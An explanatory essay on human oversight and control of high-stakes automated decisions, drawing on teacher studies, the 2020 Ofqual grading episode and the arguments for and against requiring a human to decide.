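# Human control over high-stakes AI decisions: oversight, uncertainty and indecision

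## What it means for a human to control or oversee an AI decision

Human control over AI decisions means that a person can check, change or stop what an AI system decides about someone. The work this requires is usually called human oversight. An organisation assigns someone to monitor the system and step in when it risks causing harm. Oversight matters wherever a system's output determines, or largely determines, an outcome, such as an exam grade, the reading of a brain scan, a benefits claim, a parole decision or a military strike. People in all these fields commonly call for a human to have the final say, but they are much less precise about what that human must be able to see and do. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers also use the same terms to mean different things.

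In an invented example, a school system uses software to label 10,000 pupils a year as at risk or not at risk. The software gets 200 of the labels wrong, and nobody knows beforehand which 200. A teacher checks each label as the reviewer, the person who may accept, change or reject an output. A teacher who replaces the software's label with a different one overrides it.

### Advising and deciding

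Officially, the school's software advises and the teacher decides. An advisory system gives a person a score, a summary or a recommendation, and that person makes the decision. If the system made the decision itself, its label would go into the pupil's record and the school would act on it.

The line between making a decision and contributing to one is harder to draw than it looks. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, written for federal departments, calls a decision fully automated when the system makes it alone and partially automated when the system contributes to it. A contribution can be as slight as a summary of someone's file that an officer reads before ruling on eligibility. Canada's rules cover both kinds, but not software that merely applies a legal age limit, since it replaces nobody's judgment. By contrast, under the European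 Union's *Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision.

A job description doesn't show how much influence a person has over a decision, though. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives an example from Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England. In 2017 the force introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but observers reported that they frequently went along with the tool. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, proposes a presumption: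 where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. That seems right for the school too, because the software is making the decisions if teachers sign off nearly every label without opening the pupil's file.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when an error in it does serious harm or is hard to reverse. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* turned this into a four-level scale. In its 2023 text, the effects of a decision are typically "reversible and brief" at level I, likely reversible and short-term at level II, difficult to reverse and ongoing at level III, and "irreversible and perpetual" at level IV. That text allowed a system to act without direct human involvement at levels I and II but required a human to make the final decision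 at levels III and IV. Canada amended the directive in June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*), and the current scoring questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, still includes how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed.

The severity of a decision's effects doesn't always match how hard they are to reverse. A bank that freezes the wrong account for a day may cause real distress and still put everything right by the evening. Someone can delete the school's label from a database in a second, but that doesn't make up for the year a pupil went without help.

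How much harm an error does also depends on whether the affected person can contest it. Article 7 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists criteria for judging how dangerous a use of AI is. Besides the intensity of the harm and the ease of correcting it, they include whether people can realistically opt out, and whether their status, knowledge, economic circumstances or age puts them in a weak position relative to the organisation using the system. A schoolchild is at greater risk by nearly all of these criteria. An appeal procedure helps only people who know there is a decision to appeal, and the EDPS points out that people are not always aware that an automated system has assessed them.

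### In, on and out of the loop, and in command

Engineers describe the human's role in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines three such roles. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves, which suits slow choices such as planning a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and gives guidance, which suits work too fast for step-by-step approval. With the human out of the loop, the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance, which is necessary where regular contact with an operator is impossible.

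Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sharpen the distinction between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" by asking what would happen without the human. If the human is in the loop, no decision can be made without them. Their example is a judge who receives a score for a prisoner's risk of reoffending and must still rule on parole. If the human is on the loop, the process runs without them, but they can redirect or halt it, as when an operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and intervenes if something looks wrong. Baum and Laux point out that an older scale of automation treats the step between these two as one small increment among several. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto.

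The two levels differ most in their default action, which is what happens when the human does nothing. If the school files a label only after a teacher signs it, an unread label has no effect. An unread label does take effect if the school files every label on Friday unless a teacher objects, though the two arrangements may look identical on the teacher's screen.

Automatic emergency braking puts the driver out of the loop because the car brakes faster than anyone could correct it, but someone may still have set the distance at which the brakes engage. A newer term, "human-over-the-loop", covers this kind of influence, in which people set a system's goals and limits before it acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) builds on the term. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI use the broader term "human-in-command". The web page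 *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces a definition in which a human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and can decide when and how to use it. The head of a hospital department who suspends a diagnostic tool for a whole class of patients is in command, even without having looked at any of its outputs.

The usage of these terms is not settled. The European guidelines define "in the loop" as the *capability* to intervene in every decision cycle, so a person with a veto would qualify, whereas Baum and Laux would put that person on the loop. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reserves "in the loop" for constant physical control, such as driving a car. The classification can also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the example of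 an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. If the line and the inspector are treated as one system, that system has a human in the loop, but if they are treated as two, the same inspector is overseeing the line from outside.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the "loop" metaphor altogether for decision systems. It fits remote-controlled machinery, where sensors send information one way, instructions travel back to the motors, and an engineer can literally insert a person into the circuit. A ruling on a benefit claim has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" also means informing them without expecting them to act. A vendor can exploit this ambiguity to advertise control where there is only information, a practice the title names by analogy with "greenwashing". The complaint is fair, but it counts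 against the phrase more than against the distinction it describes, because one can ask whether a system acts when the human stays silent without mentioning loops.

### Involvement, oversight, control and responsibility

Much of the confusion comes from treating involvement, oversight, control and responsibility as one thing. A human is *involved* in a decision if they take part in producing it, and *oversees* it if they monitor the system and can intervene. A human has *control* if what happens depends on their will, and is *responsible* if they have to answer for the result.

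Involvement is the easiest to arrange and guarantees the least. The clerk who types pupils' absences into the school's database is involved in every label, since the software needs the data, but never sees the labels, cannot change them and is not accountable for them. Baum and Laux describe a person closer to the decision who must click "approve" on every case and does so without thinking, and who is therefore in the loop without overseeing anything. Something similar happened in Australia between 2016 and 2019 under Robodebt, a scheme that compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally required to review the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under internal targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

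A person can oversee an AI system without being involved in its work, as the warehouse operator does on an ordinary day when the robots pick every item without help. A person can also oversee outcomes without controlling them. A senior radiologist who audits last month's diagnoses may find a pattern of errors and have the tool corrected, but last month's patients have already had their results. Manheim and Homewood borrow a definition of control from management research, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and contrast it with overseeing others' activities without acting directly.

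A person can control a decision without taking part in it, monitoring it or being responsible for it. If an engineer sets a car's braking distance and never looks at the car again, every emergency stop depends on that choice, but the engineer neither takes part in the stops nor monitors them. An employment contract or a court might or might not hold the engineer responsible for them. It is also possible to be involved in a decision without controlling it. In Britain in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Strictly, the group had no oversight either, since it could not intervene.

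People can be responsible for overseeing an AI decision without having the means to control it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used a profiling algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Client advisers were the designated supervisors and had the authority to override it. But they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Advisers under such a ban officially supervised classifications they could not change. Oversight can also fail because the responsible person isn't monitoring the system. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver, whose job was to watch and take over if needed, was watching a television show on a phone.

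A person may have to answer for something without having done anything wrong. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent sorts mail, drafts replies and declines requests. They argue that if the agent turns away the wrong person, the head owes an explanation, regardless of fault, because the head had the chance to take precautions beforehand. This is a moral proposal, and people who tie responsibility to fault will resist it. A related tradition, "meaningful human control", requires that a system's behaviour follow the relevant human reasons (tracking) and that its conduct be traceable to at least one person who understands it (tracing).

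Even people who carefully separate "oversight" from "control" disagree about what the words mean. Manheim and Homewood count measures that act before or during operation as control, and keep "oversight" for governance and review after the event. EDPS focuses on real-time oversight, because only then can a person stop an output before it takes effect. Baum and Laux place the overseer's role outside the process, so a teacher who must sign every label is part of the process and would have to take on oversight as a second role. A yearly audit might therefore satisfy a rule that requires "human oversight" under one definition but not under another.

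### A framework for oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition broad enough to cover most of these positions. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It describes human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that somebody assigns the work and trains people for it. Several people or organisations may share the work. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a diligent reviewer who catches nothing harmful does not count as effective. This is a demanding standard,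 and Baum and Laux note that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" for judging whether oversight meets it.

The framework has two layers. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, any people who use it, and the rules and routines around them. In Gaube and colleagues' example, the task is to find acute bleeding in a head scan. Software marks suspect regions and gives a probability, and a radiologist or emergency doctor interprets the image and decides on treatment. The oversight layer surrounds the task layer and has its own staff (a senior radiologist, a clinical safety officer), tools (such as software that flags possible misdiagnoses) and constraints (such as the time the hospital allows for review). The staff monitor the task layer, assess the risk and decide what to do, then either intervene or do nothing.

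The oversight layer itself usually needs dividing, since different errors are visible from different distances.

| Kind of oversight | In the hospital | In the invented school |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: correct or stop a single output before it does harm | A radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient | A teacher changes one pupil's label |
| Systemic: look across many cases and repair the system or the way people use it | A designer sees performance drifting and retrains the model | An analyst finds that wrong labels cluster in one district and has the software changed |
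| Compliance: enforce legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining | An official stops a use of the labels that the law does not allow |

The boxes in the scheme are roles, so one person can fill several. The radiologist who uses the software to reach a diagnosis belongs to the task layer, but also performs real-time oversight when overruling a wrong output. Baum and Laux accept this double role but warn that someone who works with a system all day may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest that an independent person at a higher layer can make up for part of this loss.

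Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case showed that each of the two designated overseers might have left the responsibility to the other. These trials show that the template can reveal a badly designed oversight arrangement, but they do not measure whether organisations that use it do less harm.

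Effective oversight can mean three things, each harder to achieve than the one before. The easiest is handover, in which a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, the school's software might decline to label a pupil with contradictory records and send the file to a teacher. Such a referral requires a system that can recognise its limit. EDPS warns that many systems have no mechanism for this and continue anyway.

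Error detection is more demanding, because the system gives no signal and the human has to find the mistake. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied a task close to the teacher's. In four workshops, they gave experts in psychology and computer science two exercises with 41 student answers each, all marked by an AI model, and 20 minutes to check the marks. Participants often went through every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops show that overseeing marking is very different from marking, but they recorded how the work felt and what support people wanted, so they can't be used to determine which approach catches more errors.

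The most demanding aim is synergy, in which the human and the system together do better than either would alone. To achieve it, the reviewer has to override wrong outputs and leave correct ones unchanged. A teacher who changes a correct label, for example, adds an error that the software did not make.

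## Why teachers want the final say

Teachers generally accept AI in schools as an assistant but want to keep the final say. Researchers have found some version of this view in the United States, Germany, China, Türkiye, Switzerland and Italy. Teachers' reasons vary and call for different kinds of control. A teacher who thinks the software lacks information about a pupil needs to be able to change that pupil's label. A teacher who objects to the district imposing the software on the school needs a say in what the district buys, and an override button won't help much.

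### What the software cannot see

Teachers repeatedly complain that software judges pupils on too little information. For *When AI Breaks, Teachers Repair*, Yin, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2026) held eight focus groups with 26 schoolteachers in the American Midwest between July and November 2025. The teachers wrote up cases in which a classroom AI tool had failed or might fail, then discussed them. Some of these tools were early-warning systems much like the invented school's software. One teacher said that a system had flagged a few pupils as at risk although they were doing fine. Another said that a system can mark quiet pupils as disengaged when they are listening. A teacher asked who decides how much eye contact counts as engagement, since some cultures consider eye contact disrespectful.

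Pupils make similar complaints. Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, individually interviewed 15 teachers and 16 pupils in Germany. A 16-year-old pointed out that an AI system can't tell when someone feels low and wants to work only with friends that day. A 14-year-old worried about typing mistakes after once entering the wrong thing and seeing the system choose the next task by itself about ten seconds later.

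This is a good argument for letting a teacher correct a flag, because the teacher often knows something the software doesn't. It is weaker when the software wrongly passes over a pupil, because nothing prompts the teacher to look. Two of the American teachers saw this danger. One said that a child can be in serious distress and still look fine on the screen, and another expected people to stop looking for themselves once a tool told them whom to worry about. Some of the invented school's 200 errors will involve pupils the software missed, and a teacher who opens only the flagged files will never find them.

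### Correcting mistakes about individual pupils

Nagashima and colleagues built their interviews around eight storyboards. Each showed either the pupils or the AI system making a classroom decision, such as which exercise came next or who worked with whom. The participant guessed how the story would continue, and the researchers then showed one good ending and one bad one.

Teachers stressed that they must be able to override the system's choice of exercise. A primary teacher explained that a task can prove too hard and frustrate a child, so the teacher needs to be able to change it. The same teacher admitted that teachers often misjudge this themselves, thinking a child can manage something and then having to take a step back. The case for an override here therefore depends on teachers being in the room when an exercise goes wrong and able to put it right within minutes, not on their judging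 better than software at the outset. This argument is weaker for reviewing the invented school's yearly labels, because a pupil who wrongly gets no help may not show it for months.

Teachers have more first-hand experience of automated marking and feedback, and the American focus groups described how they handle it. Some tools penalised creative answers, marked synonyms as wrong or misread a subtle argument, even when a teacher had supplied a detailed marking scheme. One teacher found that some of the feedback was "the opposite of what I was telling them". Confused pupils asked another teacher why the computer's feedback differed from the teacher's own. The teachers responded by reading the automated comments, telling pupils which to ignore, overriding some of the output and restating their own criteria for good work.

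All this takes time, and one teacher said it ended up being more work, because they had to correct the AI's feedback as well as give their own. Some accept the extra work. *Responsible AI in Education* (Yin, Karumbaiah and Acquaye, 2025), a survey of 98 schoolteachers, quotes one who regards reviewing essays by hand to ensure fairness as part of the job. Others wanted to set how much feedback the AI gave for each assignment, or to soften it for a pupil who would take it badly.

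The time needed for checking grows quickly with the number of cases. If a teacher needs three minutes to check one of the invented school's labels, checking all 10,000 takes 500 hours, and 490 of those hours are spent on labels that were already right.

### Relationships and trust

A label can change how a teacher treats a pupil even when the teacher doesn't believe it. Teachers in the American focus groups said that people watch flagged children differently without meaning to, and that once something is in the system, colleagues treat it as who the child is. Several planned to ignore the system's profile until they had got to know the pupil.

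An override comes too late to solve this problem, because the teacher has already read the label. Hiding the labels for the first few weeks of the year would help more. The complaint also applies to human judgments. One teacher did not want to be influenced by what a system "or even another teacher" had already decided about a pupil. However, a teacher who has just met a class and sets the records aside knows less about some of the pupils than the software does, so a pupil who needs help in September may wait longer for it.

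In a study in Germany by Nagashima and colleagues, many teachers feared that pupils would trust AI more than their teachers. One thought pupils would more readily accept an exercise from a computer than one a teacher had deliberately chosen. Another suspected that pupils see a motive behind a teacher's choices, such as keeping troublemakers apart when forming groups. But the pupils had mixed feelings about AI's decisions and placed more trust in their teachers, who they said had a better connection with them. The researchers warn that teachers who misjudge this may offer less help than pupils want. However, the teachers and pupils had no known link to each other, so the study doesn't show that any teacher had misread their own class.

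The pupils' preference for teachers also depended on the teacher. A good relationship gives a pupil a reason to want a human in charge, but not every pupil has a good relationship with their teacher. One 16-year-old disliked their current teacher, so hardly communicated with them. A 12-year-old feared looking stupid when asking for help in front of the class, and pupils thought it was easier to ask by sending a message through the software.

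Teachers wanted the final say over pupils as well as over software. When Nagashima and colleagues asked who should control a pupil's learning data, teachers were reluctant to leave it to the pupils, and one predicted that the weakest pupils would be the ones to withhold it. Pupils wanted to know who could see their data, but were willing to share it with their own teachers. They also partly accepted the teachers' view on who should choose exercises. A 12-year-old expected many pupils to pick easy work to get more free time. Someone who asks for "teacher control" of classroom AI may therefore want control over both the software and the pupils, and a pupil could reasonably support one and resist the other.

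### Having to explain the decision

A teacher who acts on a score may have to explain it to the pupil, the head teacher or a parent, which is difficult if nobody has explained it to the teacher. Parents would presumably demand the most explanation, but they hardly appear in these studies. One of the American teachers predicted that real-time monitoring would alarm pupils and probably their parents. Another, discussing a tool that records pupils' clicks, logins and pauses, said "no one really told us what happens with that data". Yin and colleagues conclude from such remarks that teachers expect that they will no longer be able to justify what happens in their classrooms.

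*The Ethical Compass of Digital Classrooms* (Arslan, 2026) studied the views of 62 primary school teachers in Türkiye. They called for effective control and oversight of AI tools, and wanted schools to tell those concerned how AI reaches its decisions and someone to be accountable for its errors. They may have wanted a teacher to rule on every case, but a ministry might satisfy much of what they asked for by testing tools before schools buy them and naming an official to answer for mistakes.

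The demand for reasons seems to be strongest where grades are at stake. In their 2025 survey, Yin and colleagues described one AI tool to each teacher, either for grading, for science lessons or for managing a classroom. Teachers valued transparency more for the grading tool than for the other two, by a little over half a point on a scale from −2 to 2. They also valued it more the older their pupils were. Not all of them wanted everyone to get a full explanation. One would give younger pupils a summary and keep the detail for older ones, and another doubted that pupils would read the detail.

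A teacher can override the software's label without understanding it, and can then explain the new label but not why the software disagreed. A teacher who keeps the software's label may have nothing to tell the parent except that the computer produced it. To explain the label, the teacher needs to see the evidence behind it, which is useful whoever has the final say.

### Professional authority

Some teachers object more to how the software affects their position than to its decisions. In the American focus groups, one teacher felt that the job was turning into proving that they had used the tool. Another expected administrators to insist on a system because the district had paid for it. A teacher also said that a system had flagged more pupils in their classes than in anyone else's, and that the principal had taken this as a sign of poor classroom management.

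Yin and colleagues argue that schools in this position expect teachers to answer for AI outputs without giving them a real say in choosing or evaluating the systems. They recommend that teachers take part in purchasing decisions, have a right to report outputs that don't match what they see in the classroom, and be protected from appraisal on indicators they never endorsed. Most of these measures would apply well before a teacher sees any individual label.

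University teachers in China use similar language about control, but they mean control over their own teaching. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 of them at four institutions for *Teachers’ attitudes and behavioural intentions towards AI integration in Chinese higher education*. One said that they controlled the class and would not let AI control it, and another would accept AI as a secretary but not as a leader. A third described anxiety and "a very obvious feeling of losing control" when AI-generated interpretations led her somewhere she had not intended to go. These teachers used AI mainly to prepare lessons, find material and design slides. The interviews therefore offer little evidence about who should decide a student's grade. The teachers' greatest concern was that students would hand their thinking over to AI.

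The stakes are higher in inclusive education, where teachers work with pupils whose needs differ widely and can change. Marras and Pasqualotto (2026), in *Negotiating assistive technologies and AI in inclusive education*, ran seven focus groups with 46 elementary and middle school teachers in Italian-speaking Switzerland and northern Italy. The teachers would adopt AI only on certain conditions, including professional control and clear accountability, and they worried about who would be responsible for decisions. Only 12 of them had used AI-based educational tools. Marras and Pasqualotto argue that even a small misclassification could do disproportionate harm to a neurodivergent pupil's independence and confidence. That is plausible, but they give it as a reason for doing the study and did not measure it in the focus groups.

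Professional authority is the reason most open to the charge of self-interest. A teacher whose principal counts the flags in each class has a motive to remove flags, including correct ones. But one version of the argument doesn't require teachers to be better judges than software. If a school holds a teacher responsible for what happens to a pupil, it is unfair to deny that teacher the power to affect it. Poland's employment advisers were in that position when their managers forbade overrides. This argument is about fairness to the teacher, though, and giving teachers that power might not help pupils.

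### What the surveys and interviews can show

| Study | Participants | Method | What the answers rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues (2026) | 26 schoolteachers, US Midwest | Eight focus groups | Some use of marking and tutoring tools, otherwise mostly expectations |
| Nagashima and colleagues | 15 teachers and 16 pupils, Germany | Individual interviews | Eight storyboards of imagined classrooms |
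| Arslan | 62 primary teachers, Türkiye | Qualitative analysis of teachers' responses | Teachers' opinions |
| Xiong and colleagues | 14 university teachers, China | Individual interviews | Own use, mainly for preparing lessons |
| Marras and Pasqualotto | 46 teachers in inclusive education, Switzerland and Italy | Seven focus groups | Own experience of AI tools for 12 of the 46 |
| Yin and colleagues (2025) | 98 schoolteachers | Questionnaire | Descriptions of three AI tools |

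The samples are small, and many of the participants were reacting to systems they had never used. Two of the study designs also make complaints and demands for control more likely. Yin and colleagues asked the American teachers to describe breakdowns. In Germany, one storyboard about group work ended badly because the teacher could not change the groups that the AI had formed, which showed participants the value of an override before they commented on the ending. This doesn't mean the teachers were insincere, but the studies can't establish how common these views are or how strongly teachers hold them when nobody has raised the subject.

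The 2025 survey gives a more specific reason for caution. Yin and colleagues first asked teachers how important five values were, then described a situation and asked which action they would take. The researchers scored each action by how well it served the value. On a scale from −2 to 2, fairness fell from an average of 1.77 as a stated value to 0.74 in the chosen actions, safety from 1.67 to 0.61, and transparency from 1.59 to 0.78. Performance, meaning how well the AI works, fell from 1.50 to −0.35. The questions themselves may explain some of this drop, since choosing an action usually means giving something up, while calling a value important does not. The chosen actions were also only answers on a form. Still, a teacher who says that checking the AI is essential might not do it in the evening with 30 labels left.

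The fifth value, autonomy, fell from 1.04 to 0.03. The survey's autonomy questions were about *pupils'* freedom to make choices. Teachers were wary of this because, as one put it, middle school pupils don't necessarily understand how to use the technology. So the low score may reflect a wish to keep an adult in charge, and it isn't evidence that teachers care little about their own control. The sample was also lopsided, with 91 of the 98 teachers describing themselves as white and 70 as liberal.

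None of the six studies measured whether pupils do better when a teacher has the final say. Nagashima and colleagues cite an earlier study in which teachers who received AI-based analysis of pupils' progress supported those pupils better. That finding is a reason to give teachers the analysis, but it doesn't show whether their decisions should prevail when they disagree with the software.

### England's 2020 exam grades

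In 2020, England tried something close to the opposite of what these teachers want. The government cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic. For each subject, schools sent the exam boards the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. The regulator, Ofqual, expected schools to grade generously, some more than others, so it designed an algorithm to standardise the grades.

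For most large groups, the algorithm replaced the teachers' grades. It took the school's results in that subject over the previous few years, adjusted them for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If 20 pupils took chemistry at a school where nobody had got more than a B in three years, the top-ranked pupil would also get a B, however good their work had been, unless the new group had a clearly stronger record.

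Very small groups had too little history for this method, so Ofqual relied wholly or partly on teachers' grades for them. Small groups were more common in private schools, so pupils there were more likely to keep the grades their teachers had given.

The A-level results, on which university places depend, came out on 13 August. After four days of protest over the lowered grades, the government and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm and gave pupils the school's grade, or the algorithm's where that was higher.

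The episode supports several of the teachers' complaints. The algorithm used almost no information about a pupil's own work that year except their place in a ranking. Teachers contributed to every grade by ranking their pupils, but they couldn't correct a grade that was plainly wrong. They also couldn't give a pupil a satisfying explanation, because the grade depended partly on the results of pupils who had already left the school. Even if the chemistry pupil's B was a reasonable statistical forecast, that would not explain to the pupil what they had done to deserve it.

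It is harder to argue that the teachers' grades were more accurate. In 2019, about 25 percent of A-level grades in England were an A or A*, the two highest. The algorithm would have raised that share to about 28 percent in 2020, and the return to teachers' grades raised it to about 38 percent. Attainment does not rise that much in a year, especially when schools have been closed since March. Because nobody sat the exams, it is impossible to establish which pupils got the wrong grade under either method. The change helped pupils whom the algorithm had marked down unfairly, but it also gave many others a grade they probably would not have got in an exam.

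### How reliable teachers' own judgments are

Teachers' optimism about grades was well known before 2020. In *Predicted grades*, Gill Wyness (2016) compared the A-level grades that teachers predicted for university applicants with those the applicants achieved. For each applicant's best three subjects, only 16 percent of the predictions were correct, and 75 percent were too high. Teachers have a reason to be generous, because a high prediction helps a pupil get a university offer, and they had much the same reason in 2020.

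If teachers were equally generous to everyone, pupils would still be ranked in the right order, but there is evidence that teachers also favour some groups over others. In *Test Scores, Subjective Assessment, and Stereotyping of Ethnic Minorities* (2013), Simon Burgess and Ellen Greaves compared teachers' assessments of 11-year-olds in England with the same pupils' marks in externally marked tests. Teachers tended to rate Black pupils lower than white pupils with similar test marks, and Indian and Chinese pupils higher. A teacher who has watched a child work for a year may have seen abilities that the test missed, but that would not readily explain why the differences varied by ethnicity.

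The American teachers feared that software would mistake a cultural habit for disengagement. People can make the same mistake, which weakens the argument that teachers should have the final say because software lacks context. Software may even have learned the mistake from people, if its developers trained it on teachers' past judgments. A reviewer who shares the software's bias will find its wrong labels convincing.

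None of this shows that the invented school should let its software decide alone. The school knows that the software gets 200 of 10,000 labels wrong, but it does not know how many the teachers would get wrong without it. More importantly, it does not know how many labels would still be wrong after the teachers had reviewed them all.

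## The argument that humans must decide when the stakes are high

Two arguments support leaving high-stakes decisions to humans. An instrumental argument is that human judgment leads to better outcomes. It depends partly on how many labels are still wrong after teachers have reviewed them, and a school that found its teachers were making the labels worse would have to abandon the argument. A non-instrumental argument is that institutions owe people a human decision even when a machine would decide more accurately.

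Both lead to much the same rule. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) would let AI work alone on data entry and require human supervision for content moderation. For surgical robots and autonomous weapons, it would allow AI only to support a human, who makes the final decision.

### Preventing errors

The instrumental argument has three premises:

1. AI systems make serious errors.
2. Human reviewers can detect enough of them.
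3. Reviewers' interventions do more good than harm.

Therefore a human should decide.

AI systems can make serious errors. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one official looked into it. But such errors are a reason to prefer a human decision-maker only if a human would make fewer or less harmful ones. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that machine learning often does better than people at tasks both can perform, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed cases.

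One reply is that the human and the machine may be doing different tasks. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on what is easy to quantify, and that this changes the nature of the decision. Software might predict exam failure better than any teacher and still be a poor guide to which pupils need help. This is a good reason to examine what a system predicts before using it, but a school can do that once, without having a teacher approve every label.

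The claim that humans can detect the errors is weaker. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), people often follow a model's recommendations even when the recommendations are wrong, and explanations make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct. Solove and Matsumi, who criticize automated decisions, also concede that humans often review algorithmic output badly. Taylor's case went better because the official looked at more than the result. A reviewer who has only the information the software used is much less likely to find a mistake.

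Even a reviewer who finds many errors can do more harm than good. Suppose the teachers in the invented school correct half of the 200 wrong labels. The other 9,800 labels are right, so if the teachers wrongly change just over 1 percent of those, they add as many errors as they remove. To break even, they must be 49 times as likely to change a wrong label as a right one. If the developers improve the software until only 50 labels are wrong, the figure rises to 199, so better software makes human review harder to justify on these grounds.

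This calculation gives every error equal weight, but a missed pupil may go a year without help, which is worse than the unnecessary meeting a wrong flag may lead to. So a school could reasonably accept several new false flags for each missed pupil its teachers find.

Huq gives examples of human discretion making things worse. In 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. In other studies, probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate. The probation studies are the stronger evidence, because a difference between two judges' sentences doesn't show which one was wrong, and the sentencing guidelines were a simple set of rules rather than machine learning.

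So the instrumental argument supports human review of a particular system if someone has measured the results and found that review helps, but it can't support a general rule that humans must decide.

### What institutions owe people

The non-instrumental argument has two premises:

1. An institution that makes a grave decision about someone owes them consideration by someone who can understand their reasons, answer for the decision and show mercy.
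2. A machine cannot give them this.

Therefore a human should decide, even if the machine is more accurate.

Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, bases her version of the argument on "recognition respect", Stephen Darwall's term for the respect everyone deserves as a moral agent. A judge who sends someone to prison for life should endorse that sentence for that particular person, knowing what it will do to their life. A judge who merely reads out an AI system's recommendation does not do this, even if the recommendation is right. Susienka thinks this duty is especially strong where a relationship already exists, such as between doctor and patient or judge and defendant. She also argues that people who hand over such decisions lose the habit of asking whether the rules they apply are good.

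*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) adds that those who judge should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A juror could one day be a defendant, but a machine could not. By this reasoning, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that this shared vulnerability makes mercy easier, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. UConn Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave that February, makes the more modest claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than consistency. This is easier to believe, but the argument that humans must decide depends on mercy being impossible to automate.

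Huq objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because by definition nobody is entitled to it. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to have the petition read by someone who could grant one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that shared vulnerability serves further aims, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. If the aim is to restrain cruelty, for example, a legal limit on sentences might help. This objection doesn't apply to Susienka's version, in which being recognised by another person matters for its own sake.

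Human decisions are also opaque. Huq points out that nobody can observe another person's thinking directly, and that officials and courts make many decisions without giving reasons. However, a judge who can't fully explain a decision can still listen to a new fact, reconsider and take the blame. Current AI models can also take in a new fact and write a reasoned reply, so the ability to discuss reasons no longer separates humans from machines. The argument that humans must decide now depends mostly on who can answer for the decision. Susienka argues that AI cannot take moral responsibility, because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share.

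A human decision doesn't always feel respectful either. Huq describes the indignity of going before a powerful stranger who ranks people in a hurry and may dislike them, and suggests that welfare claimants might find a machine less humiliating. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and would not necessarily stop them from having one. But she can reply that the hurried official fails to show recognition respect too. That reply makes her argument harder to satisfy, because it now requires an attentive human with enough time for the case, and an official who approves 300 outputs a day doesn't meet that standard.

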